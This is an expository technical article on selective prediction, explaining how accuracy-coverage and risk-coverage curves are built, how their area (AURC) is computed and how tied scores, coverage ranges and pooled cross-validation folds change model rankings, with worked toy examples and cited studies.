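# Selective prediction and accuracy-coverage curves: building them, measuring their area and ranking models with them

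## What a model gains and loses by withholding predictions

Selective prediction, also known by the older name classification with a reject option, lets a model withhold some of its predictions, usually those with low confidence. An ordinary classifier has to assign every case to one of a fixed set of classes, even a smudged handwritten digit, while a selective classifier can decline to answer. It then answers fewer cases, but gets a larger share of them right if it tends to be less confident when it is wrong. An accuracy-coverage curve plots that share against the fraction of cases answered, and researchers often rank models by the area under it.

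### A predictor, a score and a threshold

A selective classifier consists of a predictor, a confidence score and a threshold. The predictor assigns a class to each case. Each prediction has a confidence score, which is higher for more trusted predictions. The score is usually the probability that the model assigns to its top class, but any number that puts the predictions in order will do. The classifier withholds every prediction that scores below the threshold.

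Take a test set of $n$ cases, where case $i$ has true class $y_i$, predicted class $\hat y_i$ and confidence score $s_i$. At threshold $\theta$ let $m(\theta)$ be the number of cases with $s_i \ge \theta$. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{m(\theta)}{n}, \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers with } s_i \ge \theta}{m(\theta)},$$

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{1}{m(\theta)} \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge \theta} \ell(y_i, \hat y_i).$$

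The loss $\ell$ is the penalty for predicting $\hat y_i$ when the truth is $y_i$. With the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is one minus selective accuracy. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines coverage and risk for the whole population the cases come from, so the fractions above are estimates of those quantities.

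Two toy models, A and B, each make ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident. A errs at ranks 5 and 9, and B errs at ranks 8, 9 and 10. When neither withholds any predictions, A is more accurate, at 80 percent to B's 70 percent. If each withholds its three least confident predictions, coverage drops to 0.7 and B becomes more accurate, with all seven of its remaining predictions correct compared with six of seven (86 percent) for A.

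The vocabulary varies. Some authors report the rejection rate, which is one minus coverage, and some use an uncertainty score, which is a confidence score with the order reversed. In conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible classes for each case, coverage means the probability that the set contains the true class. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) combines the two ideas by using conformal prediction to put guarantees on the error of a classifier that may reject. Completeness is another name for coverage in the sense used here, but astronomers usually use it to mean the recall of one class. A catalogue that lists 80 of the 100 quasars in a patch of sky is 80 percent complete, however many other objects the classifier labelled.

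### The price of a withheld case

When a model withholds a prediction, someone or something else must handle the case, or the user gets no answer. *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) considers passing such cases to a human expert or to a second classifier that is more reliable but more expensive (today, perhaps a larger model). *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists three benefits of withholding predictions: better performance on the remaining cases, more trust from users, and time saved as long as people rarely need to step in.

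That last condition is one reason why completeness has a drawback. The other is that a threshold rarely withholds only errors. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) calls the correct predictions withheld along with them false rejects. If model A withholds its two least confident predictions, it loses one error (rank 9) and one correct prediction (rank 10), and its selective accuracy rises to 87.5 percent. Withholding the error at rank 5 as well would mean raising the threshold until it withholds six predictions, four of them correct.

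How many predictions a model must withhold to reach a given accuracy depends on its confidence score. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, worked out the two limiting cases for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had scored dozens of systems for reading handwritten characters. If a system rejects cases at random, the error rate among the remaining cases stays the same on average. If it rejects perfectly, it withholds only errors until none are left, and an initial error rate $e_0$ falls to $(e_0 - r)/(1 - r)$ at rejection rate $r$. On the handwritten digit test, the error rate at first fell 53 to 74 percent as fast as it would under perfect rejection for all but three of the systems that supplied confidence scores.

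One of the three exceptions was the most accurate system on the digits, which had an error rate of about 1.6 percent when it rejected nothing but gained by far the least from rejecting, at roughly 5 percent of the perfect pace. A system can therefore be accurate without having a useful confidence score. Geist also read 10,000 of the digits by eye, setting aside the 1.22 percent that looked ambiguous and misreading 0.35 percent of the rest. That error rate was less than a quarter of the best machine's at the same rejection rate. Another entrant's rejections looked unusually efficient because its developers had deliberately submitted an illegal character for most of the digits that the system then rejected. Those answers could only be wrong, which also raised the system's error rate at full coverage.

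Hendrickx and colleagues separate two reasons a prediction might deserve low confidence. In ambiguity rejection, the case lies in a region where the classes overlap or where the model's form can't fit the true boundary, and more training data may not help. In novelty rejection, the case is unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a sensor broke. A score computed from the predictor's own output suits ambiguity. For novelty, engineers typically add a separate filter before the predictor to check how closely each case resembles the training data. This filter works with any predictor, but it shares no information with the predictor and so can't use the pattern of its mistakes.

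### From Chow to the risk-coverage trade-off

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, trace the decision theory of rejection to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on machines that read characters. Chow assigned one penalty to a wrong answer and another to a rejection, then chose decisions to minimise the expected total penalty.

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection $c$. If the most probable class has probability $p$, answering has an expected loss of $1 - p$, so the classifier should answer when $1 - p < c$ and withhold when $1 - p > c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class case with $c = 0.2$, where the classifier predicts positive if the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, predicts negative if it is below 0.2, and withholds in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore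 lead to the same decision. With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so answering has an expected loss of at most 0.5 and the classifier should never withhold when $c > 0.5$.

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) relates the error and rejection probabilities of the optimum system. Suppose such a system withholds predictions on a small slice of cases, each with probability $t$ of being wrong. The probability of an error, counted over all cases, then falls by $t$ times the size of the slice. The system withholds the cases with the highest $t$ first, so each rejection reduces the error probability most at the start and less and less as the desired error rate falls. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes this consequence of Chow's relation. The result assumes that the probabilities are exactly right, but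 in practice a model has only estimates of them.

Researchers plotted error or accuracy against the fraction rejected well before the curves had a settled name. Geist and Wilkinson drew them for the digit readers in 1992, and Pietraszek mentions coverage-accuracy graphs from 1994. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010) named one version in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, while working on the classification of tissue samples from gene-expression data. They tested the common assumption that the best classifier without a reject option is also the best with one, and found it false. In one of their simulations, a support vector machine was more accurate than a random forest with nothing rejected, 87 percent to 85, but less accurate when each rejected half the cases. They suggested only as an idea for future work that the area under the curve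 might prove useful, though Estienne and colleagues credit them with that measure too.

In the same year, El-Yaniv and Wiener developed a theory of the old reject option, which they called selective classification. They asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can reach from a limited number of training examples. A classifier that withholds every prediction has zero risk, so the interesting question is what share of cases it can answer without ever making an error. They studied the noise-free case, in which at least one rule available to the learner labels every case correctly. Their strategy keeps all the rules that agree with the training data and answers a new case only when those rules all give the same label. The correct rule is among them, so a unanimous answer cannot be wrong.

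For a finite repertoire, the guaranteed coverage of this strategy approaches 1 as training examples accumulate, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. For an infinite repertoire, this guarantee does not hold in general. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution on which any learner of linear classifiers that is required to have zero risk must reject every case.

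### Three problems and one kind of rule

Chow's formulation requires a numerical penalty for a rejection, which is often unknown. The penalties for an error and a rejection may not even have the same units. Pietraszek also found in simulations that the number of withheld cases depended heavily on the chosen penalties, and proposed two alternatives that don't require a rejection penalty.

The bounded-abstention model sets the lowest acceptable coverage and minimizes selective risk. For example, if 1,000 cases arrive every hour and staff can examine only 100 of them, the classifier may withhold predictions on at most a tenth. The bounded-improvement model sets the highest acceptable selective risk and maximizes coverage. Pietraszek gives the example of a medical test that must bring its misclassification cost down to a set level with as few abstentions as possible.

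We can use model A for all three problems. Only its threshold can change, so we choose how many of its ten ranked predictions to accept.

| Problem | Fixed in advance | Aim | Best choice for model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | Rejection cost of 0.3 | Lowest average cost | Accept 8, average cost 0.16 |
| Bounded-abstention | Coverage of at least 0.7 | Lowest selective risk | Accept 8, selective risk 0.125 |
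| Bounded-improvement | Selective risk of at most 0.15 | Highest coverage | Accept 8, coverage 0.8 |

The average cost in the first row is selective risk times coverage plus the rejection cost times the fraction withheld, or $0.125 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2$. The three answers are the same because of the numbers in the second column. At a rejection cost of 0.2, accepting only the first four predictions would give the lowest average cost.

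The best rule has the same form in all three problems. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved this for any number of classes and any loss. The rule uses the conditional risk $r(x)$, the expected loss of the classifier's prediction on a case with features $x$. For a suitable threshold $\alpha$, it answers when $r(x) < \alpha$, withholds when $r(x) > \alpha$, and answers with some fixed probability when the two are equal. The best predictor to combine with this rule is the Bayes classifier, which always picks the class with the lowest expected loss. If a given predictor is worse than the Bayes classifier, a rule of the same form is still the best way to choose which cases to answer.

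Only the threshold differs between the problems. In Chow's problem, it equals the rejection cost. In the bounded-improvement problem, it is generally higher than the permitted risk, because the limit applies to the average risk over the answered cases. Suppose half of all cases have a conditional risk of 0, the other half have a conditional risk of 0.4, and the permitted selective risk is 0.1. The classifier can answer all the zero-risk cases and a third of the others, chosen at random. Coverage is then two thirds, the selective risk is exactly 0.1, and the threshold is 0.4.

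The rule uses $r(x)$ only to order cases. Any score that gives the same order works equally well once the threshold is adjusted, and Franc and colleagues call such a score a proper uncertainty score. This is a good reason to judge a confidence score by its whole curve, since the same ordering works for any abstention penalty, coverage or risk limit a later user might set.

The theorem, however, makes the large assumption that the true distribution of cases is known. El-Yaniv and Wiener did not assume this, and they found that the best selection rule in their setting does not come from thresholding a soft classification score. The two results are compatible because the theorem describes the best rule for someone who knows the risk of every case, while El-Yaniv and Wiener studied what a learner can guarantee from a sample. Real systems are in the learner's position. They threshold an estimated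 score, so how well that score sorts cases by risk has to be measured.

### Ranking is not calibration

A confidence score ranks well if wrong predictions tend to have lower scores than right ones. It is calibrated if its values match the probability that a prediction is correct, so that about 80 percent of predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct.

Scores can be calibrated without ranking predictions usefully, and they can rank predictions well without being calibrated. If model A gave all ten of its predictions a score of 0.8, the score would be calibrated on those ten cases but useless for deciding which to withhold. Halving every score of a well-calibrated model ruins the calibration but keeps the order. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) points out that a recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leads to the same accepted cases at any given coverage, so selective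 accuracy does not change. Some recalibration methods do reorder cases a little, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports small improvements from this, but also finds that some methods make the ranking worse.

Estienne and colleagues regard this insensitivity to calibration as a major flaw in the area under the risk-coverage curve, which plots error rate instead of accuracy against coverage, because scores that do not reflect the probability of being correct are hard to interpret. The objection is strongest when there is no labelled data for tuning a threshold. Someone who knows only the rejection cost $c$ would follow Chow and answer whenever the score exceeds $1 - c$, but with an uncalibrated score that threshold can be badly wrong even if the ranking is perfect.

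## Drawing the curve from a test set

To draw an accuracy-coverage curve, we need a test set with true labels, a model's prediction for each case and a confidence score for each prediction. (A model that decides for itself when to abstain gives a single point instead of a curve.) The procedure has four steps:

1. Mark each prediction right or wrong and record its confidence score.
2. Sort the predictions from most to least confident.
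3. For each $k$ from 1 to $n$, divide the number of correct predictions among the top $k$ by $k$.
4. Plot this running accuracy against the coverage, $k/n$.

If no two predictions share a score, a threshold at the $k$-th highest score accepts exactly the top $k$. Moving the threshold within the gap between two neighbouring scores doesn't change which predictions are accepted, so the $n$ points cover every possible threshold. Recounting at each threshold takes on the order of $n^2$ operations. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, note that sorting once and keeping a running total takes only on the order of $n \ln n$.

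For models A and B, the steps give this table:

| Coverage | A's next prediction | A's selective accuracy | B's next prediction | B's selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 1/1 = 1.000 | right | 1/1 = 1.000 |
| 20% | right | 2/2 = 1.000 | right | 2/2 = 1.000 |
| 30% | right | 3/3 = 1.000 | right | 3/3 = 1.000 |
| 40% | right | 4/4 = 1.000 | right | 4/4 = 1.000 |
| 50% | wrong | 4/5 = 0.800 | right | 5/5 = 1.000 |
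| 60% | right | 5/6 = 0.833 | right | 6/6 = 1.000 |
| 70% | right | 6/7 = 0.857 | right | 7/7 = 1.000 |
| 80% | right | 7/8 = 0.875 | wrong | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| 90% | wrong | 7/9 = 0.778 | wrong | 7/9 = 0.778 |
| 100% | right | 8/10 = 0.800 | wrong | 7/10 = 0.700 |

B is better from 50 to 70 percent coverage, the models tie at 80 and 90 percent, and A is better only at 100 percent. Withholding more predictions can also lower accuracy. A gets its fifth-ranked prediction wrong and the next three right, so its accuracy is 0.8 at 50 percent coverage and 0.875 at 80 percent. On this test set there is no reason to run A at 50, 60 or 70 percent coverage, because at 80 percent it answers more cases and gets a larger share of them right.

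### Random and perfect withholding

Two reference curves make the plot easier to read: Geist and Wilkinson's limiting cases of random and perfect rejection. Random rejection gives, on average, a flat line at the full-coverage accuracy $a$, though a single random order of ten cases can stray far from it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on matching mass spectra to molecular structures, uses the risk form of this baseline, a constant risk equal to the overall error rate.

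Perfect rejection requires every correct prediction to rank above every error. At coverage $c$, the selective accuracy is then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{perfect}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a, \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

In a perfect ordering, the model first answers the $an$ cases it gets right. Every answer after those is an error, so once coverage $c$ exceeds $a$, $an$ of the $cn$ answers are correct. For model A, the perfect-ordering curve stays at 1 up to 80 percent coverage, then falls to 0.889 at 90 percent and 0.8 at 100 percent. Model B's three errors come last in its ordering, so its own curve is the same as its perfect-ordering curve.

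*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) calls this ordering optimal in hindsight, because finding it requires the true labels. In the paper's example, a classifier with a 29 percent error rate would keep its selective risk at zero up to 71 percent coverage. Often no real score could come close. If every prediction had an 80 percent chance of being right and nothing in the input indicated which would fail, no score could beat the flat line on average. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* treats such unpredictability in the labels as one of several separate causes of the gap between a real curve and the perfect one.

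Most real curves lie between the two references, but a curve can dip below the flat line. At 90 percent coverage, A's selective accuracy is 0.778, slightly below the 0.8 expected from withholding one case at random.

### Which score to sort by

A curve describes a model together with its confidence score, so one model can have several curves. Most scores are computed from the class probabilities. Three common choices are the largest probability $p_1$, the margin $p_1 - p_2$ between the largest and second largest, and the entropy $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, where low entropy means high confidence.

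With two classes, the top-class probability $p_1$, the margin and the entropy all give the same order, because the margin is $2p_1 - 1$ and the entropy falls steadily as $p_1$ rises from 0.5 to 1. With more classes they can disagree. Suppose a classifier gives one image the probabilities 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01 and another image 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The top-class probability and the entropy both rank the first image higher. The margin ranks it lower because its top two probabilities are closer together.

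The choice among these three may hardly matter. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) sorted 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set by top-class probability and by entropy, and the rank correlation between the two orders rounded to 1.000. The areas under their risk-coverage curves (AURC, where lower is better) were 0.00860 and 0.00857. Sorting by how far the network's internal representation of an image lay from the average for its predicted class gave a much worse AURC of 0.01845. That result comes from one network trained once and a deliberately simple measure of distance.

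An ensemble of models offers more choices of score. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *ASPEST*, average the members' class probabilities and use the largest average, which drops when the members disagree. Another option is to measure the disagreement directly, for instance by the variance of the predicted class's probability. de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, reviewed 53 papers, most of them on signals such as EEG and ECG, and found only one that compared these two scores for rejection. In that paper, the average probability improved accuracy more. They also complain that papers often don't describe their measure fully enough for anyone to reproduce it.

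For language models, a score can come from sampling several answers to the same question and checking how well they agree. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) reproduced a study of this kind by Zhao under a preregistered plan. Zhao cut off a model's written reasoning after each step, sampled five short completions and computed the entropy of their final answers. A chain of reasoning was flagged as reliable if the entropy never rose from one step to the next by more than a tiny tolerance. Cochran ran four open-weight models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (1,319 grade-school problems) and the harder MATH-500 (500 problems). The flag predicted correctness. For the model Zhao used, flagged chains were more accurate than the rest by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500.

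Scores from repeated samples need care if the same samples also determine the answer. Cochran marked a problem correct when the majority of the last five samples was right, and computed the final entropy from the same five. On a subsample of 100 MATH-500 problems, the chance that a correct answer had lower final entropy than a wrong one was 0.772 with this marking. It fell to 0.698 when Cochran instead marked the answer in the original chain.

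### Only the order matters

Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the curve unchanged, because each old threshold corresponds to a new one that accepts the same cases. Examples include taking logarithms of the probabilities, squaring them, and recalibrating them in a way that preserves their order.

Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, is not always such a transformation when there are three or more classes. It divides the network's raw outputs by a constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities. This keeps the order of the classes within each case but can change the order of the cases. At $T = 0.5$, the top-class probabilities of the two images above go from 0.52 and 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.67, which reverses their order.

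The word "strictly" matters too, because rounding the scores before saving them creates ties even though it never reverses the order of two cases. Histogram binning, another recalibration method, also creates ties because it gives all scores within an interval the same new value.

### Tied scores

When several predictions share a score, sorting by score doesn't determine their order, and many programs keep the order of the data file. Suppose A's predictions at ranks 5 to 8 all had the same score. One of the four is wrong, and its place in the file would determine whether the selective accuracy at 50 percent coverage was 0.8 or 1. The average of the ten running accuracies, a common estimate of the area under the curve, could range from 0.894 to 0.945. B's average is 0.935, so the order of the file could decide which model looks better.

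A fairer rule is to use the expected value under a random order. If $b$ predictions rank above the tied block, $C$ of them correct, and the block contains $m$ predictions, $c$ of them correct, then the expected selective accuracy after accepting $j$ from the block is

$$\frac{C + j\,c/m}{b + j}.$$

For the tied version of A, this gives an accuracy of $(4 + 0.75)/5 = 0.95$ at 50 percent coverage and an average of 0.921 over the whole curve. Gogulapati uses this rule.

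Zhou and colleagues' AURC formula instead treats tied cases as one block and gives every member the selective risk of accepting the entire block. A's selective accuracy would then be 0.875 at all four tied ranks, for an average of 0.908. This matches the behavior of a plain threshold, which must accept all the tied cases or none. The expected-value rule describes a system that may also choose among tied cases at random.

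Ties are common because many networks give large numbers of cases a confidence of almost exactly 1. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) traced considerable noise in the AURC to an earlier program that counted each tied case as a separate step. Scores based on a handful of samples tie even more often. Across all of Cochran's runs, the entropy of five sampled answers took only 13 distinct values.

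Cochran's study got a null result instead of a positive one because it had no rule for handling ties. The registered prediction was that a trained filter would let through fewer errors than Zhao's flag at the same coverage. One of the filter's two inputs could take only six values, so many problems had the same score. The code accepted every problem scoring at or above a threshold, so it took in whole blocks of tied problems and exceeded the intended coverage, in one case reaching 87 percent instead of 59. None of the eight comparisons showed a statistically clear improvement.

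Cochran then accepted exactly the intended number of problems, broke ties at random and averaged over 100 draws. For the model named in the registered prediction, the error rate among accepted answers was now 1.4 points lower than the flag's on GSM8K and 15.5 points lower on MATH-500, and both 95 percent intervals excluded zero. The tie rule doesn't depend on which answers are right, but Cochran chose it after discovering the mismatch in coverage, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than if the plan had included the rule.

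### The left end of the curve

The left end of the curve is estimated from very few cases. If the true selective accuracy is $p$, its estimate from $k$ answers has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. For $p = 0.95$, that is 0.049 with 20 answers and 0.005 with 2,000. The points are also correlated, because each set of accepted cases contains all the smaller ones. If A's error at rank 5 had been at rank 1 instead, the first four running accuracies would have been 0, 0.5, 0.667 and 0.75, and the average over the whole curve would have dropped from 0.894 to 0.686.

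Even on a large test set, a single error can noticeably change the selective risk if the model makes few confident errors. Gogulapati's classifier made 708 errors on 10,000 images, but only 8 of them were among the 5,000 predictions with the lowest entropy. One more or one fewer error among those 5,000 would change the selective risk at 50% coverage by an eighth.

At zero coverage there are no answers to average, and authors disagree about which value to use. Chen and colleagues set the accuracy to 1, while *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* sets it to 0. Gogulapati leaves the risk undefined. If we join the points with straight lines and there are no ties, choosing 0 instead of 1 lowers the area by $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of test cases. That is 0.05 for ten cases and negligible for ten thousand.

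Ties for the highest score can make the choice matter on a test set of any size. Suppose 40 percent of predictions share the highest score and 5 percent of those are wrong. The lowest coverage a threshold can reach is then 0.4, and the curve below that depends on convention. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* found a program that let the risk drop to zero there, which favours methods that give many cases the top score. The paper's own code extends the risk at 0.4 back to zero coverage. In this example, this correction would add $0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.02$ to the AURC, more than twice the total area Gogulapati measured for the top-class probability.

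### From points to an area

The usual way to reduce the curve to a number is to average the $n$ running accuracies, or the $n$ running error rates for the AURC. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines the AURC this way and states that it assumes no ties. Chen and colleagues use the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and measures the area beneath them. If accuracy is set to 1 at zero coverage and there are no ties, the trapezoid area exceeds the plain average by exactly $(1-a)/(2n)$. The difference is 0.01 for model A, but would be 0.0001 for 1,000 cases at the same accuracy. The sum and integral are also close in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, where the AURC of the perfect-ordering curve is 0.04802 as a sum and 0.04800 as an integral.

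The range of coverage matters much more, as the two toy models show:

| Way of computing the area | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten running accuracies | 0.894 | 0.935 |
| Trapezoid rule from 0 to 1, accuracy 1 at zero coverage | 0.904 | 0.950 |
| Trapezoid rule from 0.1 to 1, divided by the width 0.9 | 0.894 | 0.945 |
| Average over coverages up to 0.4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average over coverages of 0.8 and above | 0.818 | 0.784 |

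B has the larger area over the full curve, the models tie if we stop at 40 percent coverage, and A has the larger area at coverages of 80 percent and above. A truncated area can be the right measure for a user who knows which coverages are realistic. But readers can't interpret it, or compare it with another study's, unless the authors state the range.

Zhao's paper reported an AURC alongside the selective accuracy at 73.7 percent coverage, the share of problems that the flag accepted, but did not state the coverage range for the area. Cochran could not tell whether the area also stopped at 73.7 percent, because two clues conflicted. The flag had the same AURC, 0.311, as a count of the steps at which entropy rose. Both scores put the same 221 problems first, so they would tie if the area ended at 73.7 percent but would generally differ over the full curve. However, the paper also gave an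 AURC of 0.068 for a perfect ordering of its 300 problems, which is closer to the full-range value. At 63 percent accuracy, a perfect ordering would score roughly 0.08 over the full range and only about 0.01 over the truncated one.

Cochran therefore computed everything both ways to test Zhao's report that the flag beat simpler scores such as the entropy at the final step. The final entropy had the lower AURC in seven of the eight combinations of model and problem set over the full curve, and in six with the area cut off at 73.7 percent. The result changed for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, where the final entropy had an AURC of 0.126 against the flag's 0.131 over the full curve, but 0.119 against 0.110 over the truncated one. Zhao's claim fails in most of the eight combinations over either range, so the omission made little difference to the conclusion here. The comparison is also somewhat unfair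 to the flag, which has only two values and can't order the problems within either group.

Even the name AURC does not always refer to the same quantity. *Cycles of Thought* (2024) uses it for the sum of selective accuracy times coverage over all $n$ points. Higher is better on this measure, where A scores 4.7 and B scores 4.9.

### Averaging or pooling folds

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five folds and train five times, each time testing on the fold left out. They can then draw five curves and average their areas, or pool all the predictions and draw one curve.

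The two methods can give very different results, because pooling compares confidence scores from different models. Suppose one model's scores run from 0.9 to 1 and another's from 0.5 to 0.8, and each model's errors have its lowest scores. Both models have perfect-ordering curves, but in the pooled ranking the first model's errors rank above all the second model's correct predictions.

Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, report both versions. They classified 917 images of single cervical cells as normal or abnormal, and compared one network with an ensemble of that network and another. In accuracy the two were close, at 96.6 percent for the single network and 97.3 percent for the ensemble, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AURC separated them more clearly:

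| | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| AURC, average of five folds | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| AURC, pooled predictions | 0.0072 | 0.0020 |
| Coverage before the first error, pooled | 18.3% | 72.8% |

Pooling the folds raised the single network's area by 60 percent and slightly lowered the ensemble's, so the single network's area went from about 2 times the ensemble's to 3.6 times. Albzour and Lam note that they recalibrated each fold with its own temperature, which puts the pooled scores on different scales. They base their statistical claims on the separate folds, and the ensemble had the lower area in all five. Using separate folds is the sounder choice if a hospital would use one trained model, because a pooled curve describes five models sharing a single threshold, which is a less likely arrangement.

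The figures for coverage before the first error come from the pooled curve, and each depends on a single image. The single network made its first error after about 168 of the 917 predictions, or 18.3 percent. If it had classified that image correctly, the figure would have been higher, perhaps by a lot. The ensemble missed more abnormal cells than the single network, 14 against 10, but the AURC does not reflect this because it counts every error equally.

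Albzour and Lam also use an unusual formula for the area. They state that they integrate from $1/n$ to 1 and divide by the width of that range. With about 183 test images per fold, the division raises each area by only about half a percent, far less than the effect of pooling.

### What to report with a curve

- The exact formula for the confidence score, and whether it uses probabilities from before or after recalibration.
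- How the authors decided which answers were correct, especially if the score and the answer come from the same samples.
- The number of test cases and the number of errors. Together they fix both reference curves and show how few errors the left end rests on.
- The rule for tied scores, and the size of the largest tied block.
- The formula for the area, its range of coverage, the value at zero coverage, and whether higher or lower is better.
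- For several folds or training runs, whether the area is an average or comes from pooled predictions, with the separate values if there are only a few.
- Error counts at several coverages. de Jong and colleagues advise showing a range of thresholds, since the right balance is rarely known in advance. Gogulapati's counts for entropy are 8, 43, 98 and 281 errors at 50, 70, 80 and 90 percent coverage.
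- If possible, a file with each prediction's score and whether it was right, so that others can redraw the curve under a different convention.

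## What the area under the curve averages

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages. If $R(c)$ is the selective risk at coverage $c$, then

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 R(c)\,dc.$$

On a test set of $n$ cases without ties, the usual estimate is the mean of the $n$ running error rates:

$$\widehat{\text{AURC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ell_j,$$

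where $\ell_j$ is the loss on the prediction at rank $j$, counting from the most confident. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* proposed this measure in 2018, when researchers had no agreed way to compare confidence scores. It has since become the most common measure that covers every threshold, according to Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*.

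The running accuracies of models A and B average 0.894 and 0.935. AURC is one minus this average, which gives 0.106 for A and 0.065 for B. B's lower AURC ranks it well ahead of A, even though B gets one more prediction wrong.

### A coverage drawn at random

Franc and colleagues interpret the AURC as an estimate of the expected selective risk when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. For model A, we could roll a ten-sided die, accept that many predictions and note the error rate among them. Over many rolls, the error rate would average 10.6 percent.

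Nobody runs a classifier at coverages drawn uniformly at random. A clinic or a bank would pick a coverage that suits its staff and its tolerance for errors, then mostly stick to it. The uniform draw makes more sense as a way to represent a benchmark author's uncertainty about which coverages users will want, but it is still an assumption about those users. It gives coverages below 10 percent as much weight as coverages above 90 percent, and it gives half of the total weight to thresholds that withhold more than half of all predictions.

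Some users work at low coverage. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) targets that region and prefers an AURC-based measure partly for that reason. But a team that can review at most a fifth of its cases needs coverage of at least 0.8. Model A does better on average in that range, so choosing by a uniform average over all coverages gives this team the wrong model.

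### What each error adds

We can also add up the area error by error. An error at rank $r$ has no effect on the running error rate until the model has accepted $r$ predictions. From then on it is one of the $k$ accepted predictions at every $k \ge r$, and adds $1/k$ to the error rate there. Its total contribution to the AURC is

$$w_r = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{r+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

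With ten predictions, the weights are:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.293 | 0.193 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

A's errors at ranks 5 and 9 add 0.085 and 0.021, which gives 0.106 again. B's three errors add 0.065 in total, less than A's error at rank 5 alone.

The weights sum to 1, so the AURC is a weighted average of the losses. The ordinary error rate gives every case a weight of $1/n$, here 0.1. The AURC gives more weight than that to roughly the most confident 37 percent of cases ($1/e$ on a large test set) and less to the rest. An error at rank 1 weighs about 29 times as much as one at rank 10, the last rank. The ratio between the first and last weights grows with the size of the test set and is about 98,000 for 10,000 cases.

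The steepness comes from including low coverages in the average. If we average only over coverages of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, an error anywhere in the first eight ranks adds the same 0.112 to the average error rate, because we accept all eight predictions at each of those coverages. An error at rank 1 matters more than one at rank 8 only to someone who might accept fewer than eight predictions.

With the 0/1 loss, an error's weight depends only on its rank. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *UtilityBench* that such a measure can't distinguish two systems that err at the same ranks, even if one system's mistakes are much more harmful.

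### The same weights for a whole population

Zhou and colleagues define the AURC for the population that the test cases come from. Pick a case at random, use its confidence score as the threshold and take the selective risk at that threshold. The population AURC is the average over all such picks. This is the uniform draw again, because the coverage at a randomly picked case's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if there are no ties. Rearranging the average gives a weighted loss:

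$$\text{AURC} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln(1 - G(x))\;\ell(x)\big].$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the loss on case $x$, and $G(x)$ is the fraction of the population whose confidence is no higher than that of $x$.

This formula counts from the least confident case upwards, so it takes a little work to match it with the sum above. The quantity $1 - G(x)$ is the fraction of cases more confident than $x$. Call it $u$. As the threshold falls, the model starts to answer $x$ at coverage $u$, and it keeps answering $x$ at every higher coverage. Where the discrete sum added $1/k$ for each $k$ from $r$ to $n$, we now integrate $1/c$ from $u$ to 1, and

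$$\int_u^1 \frac{dc}{c} = -\ln u = -\ln(1 - G(x)).$$

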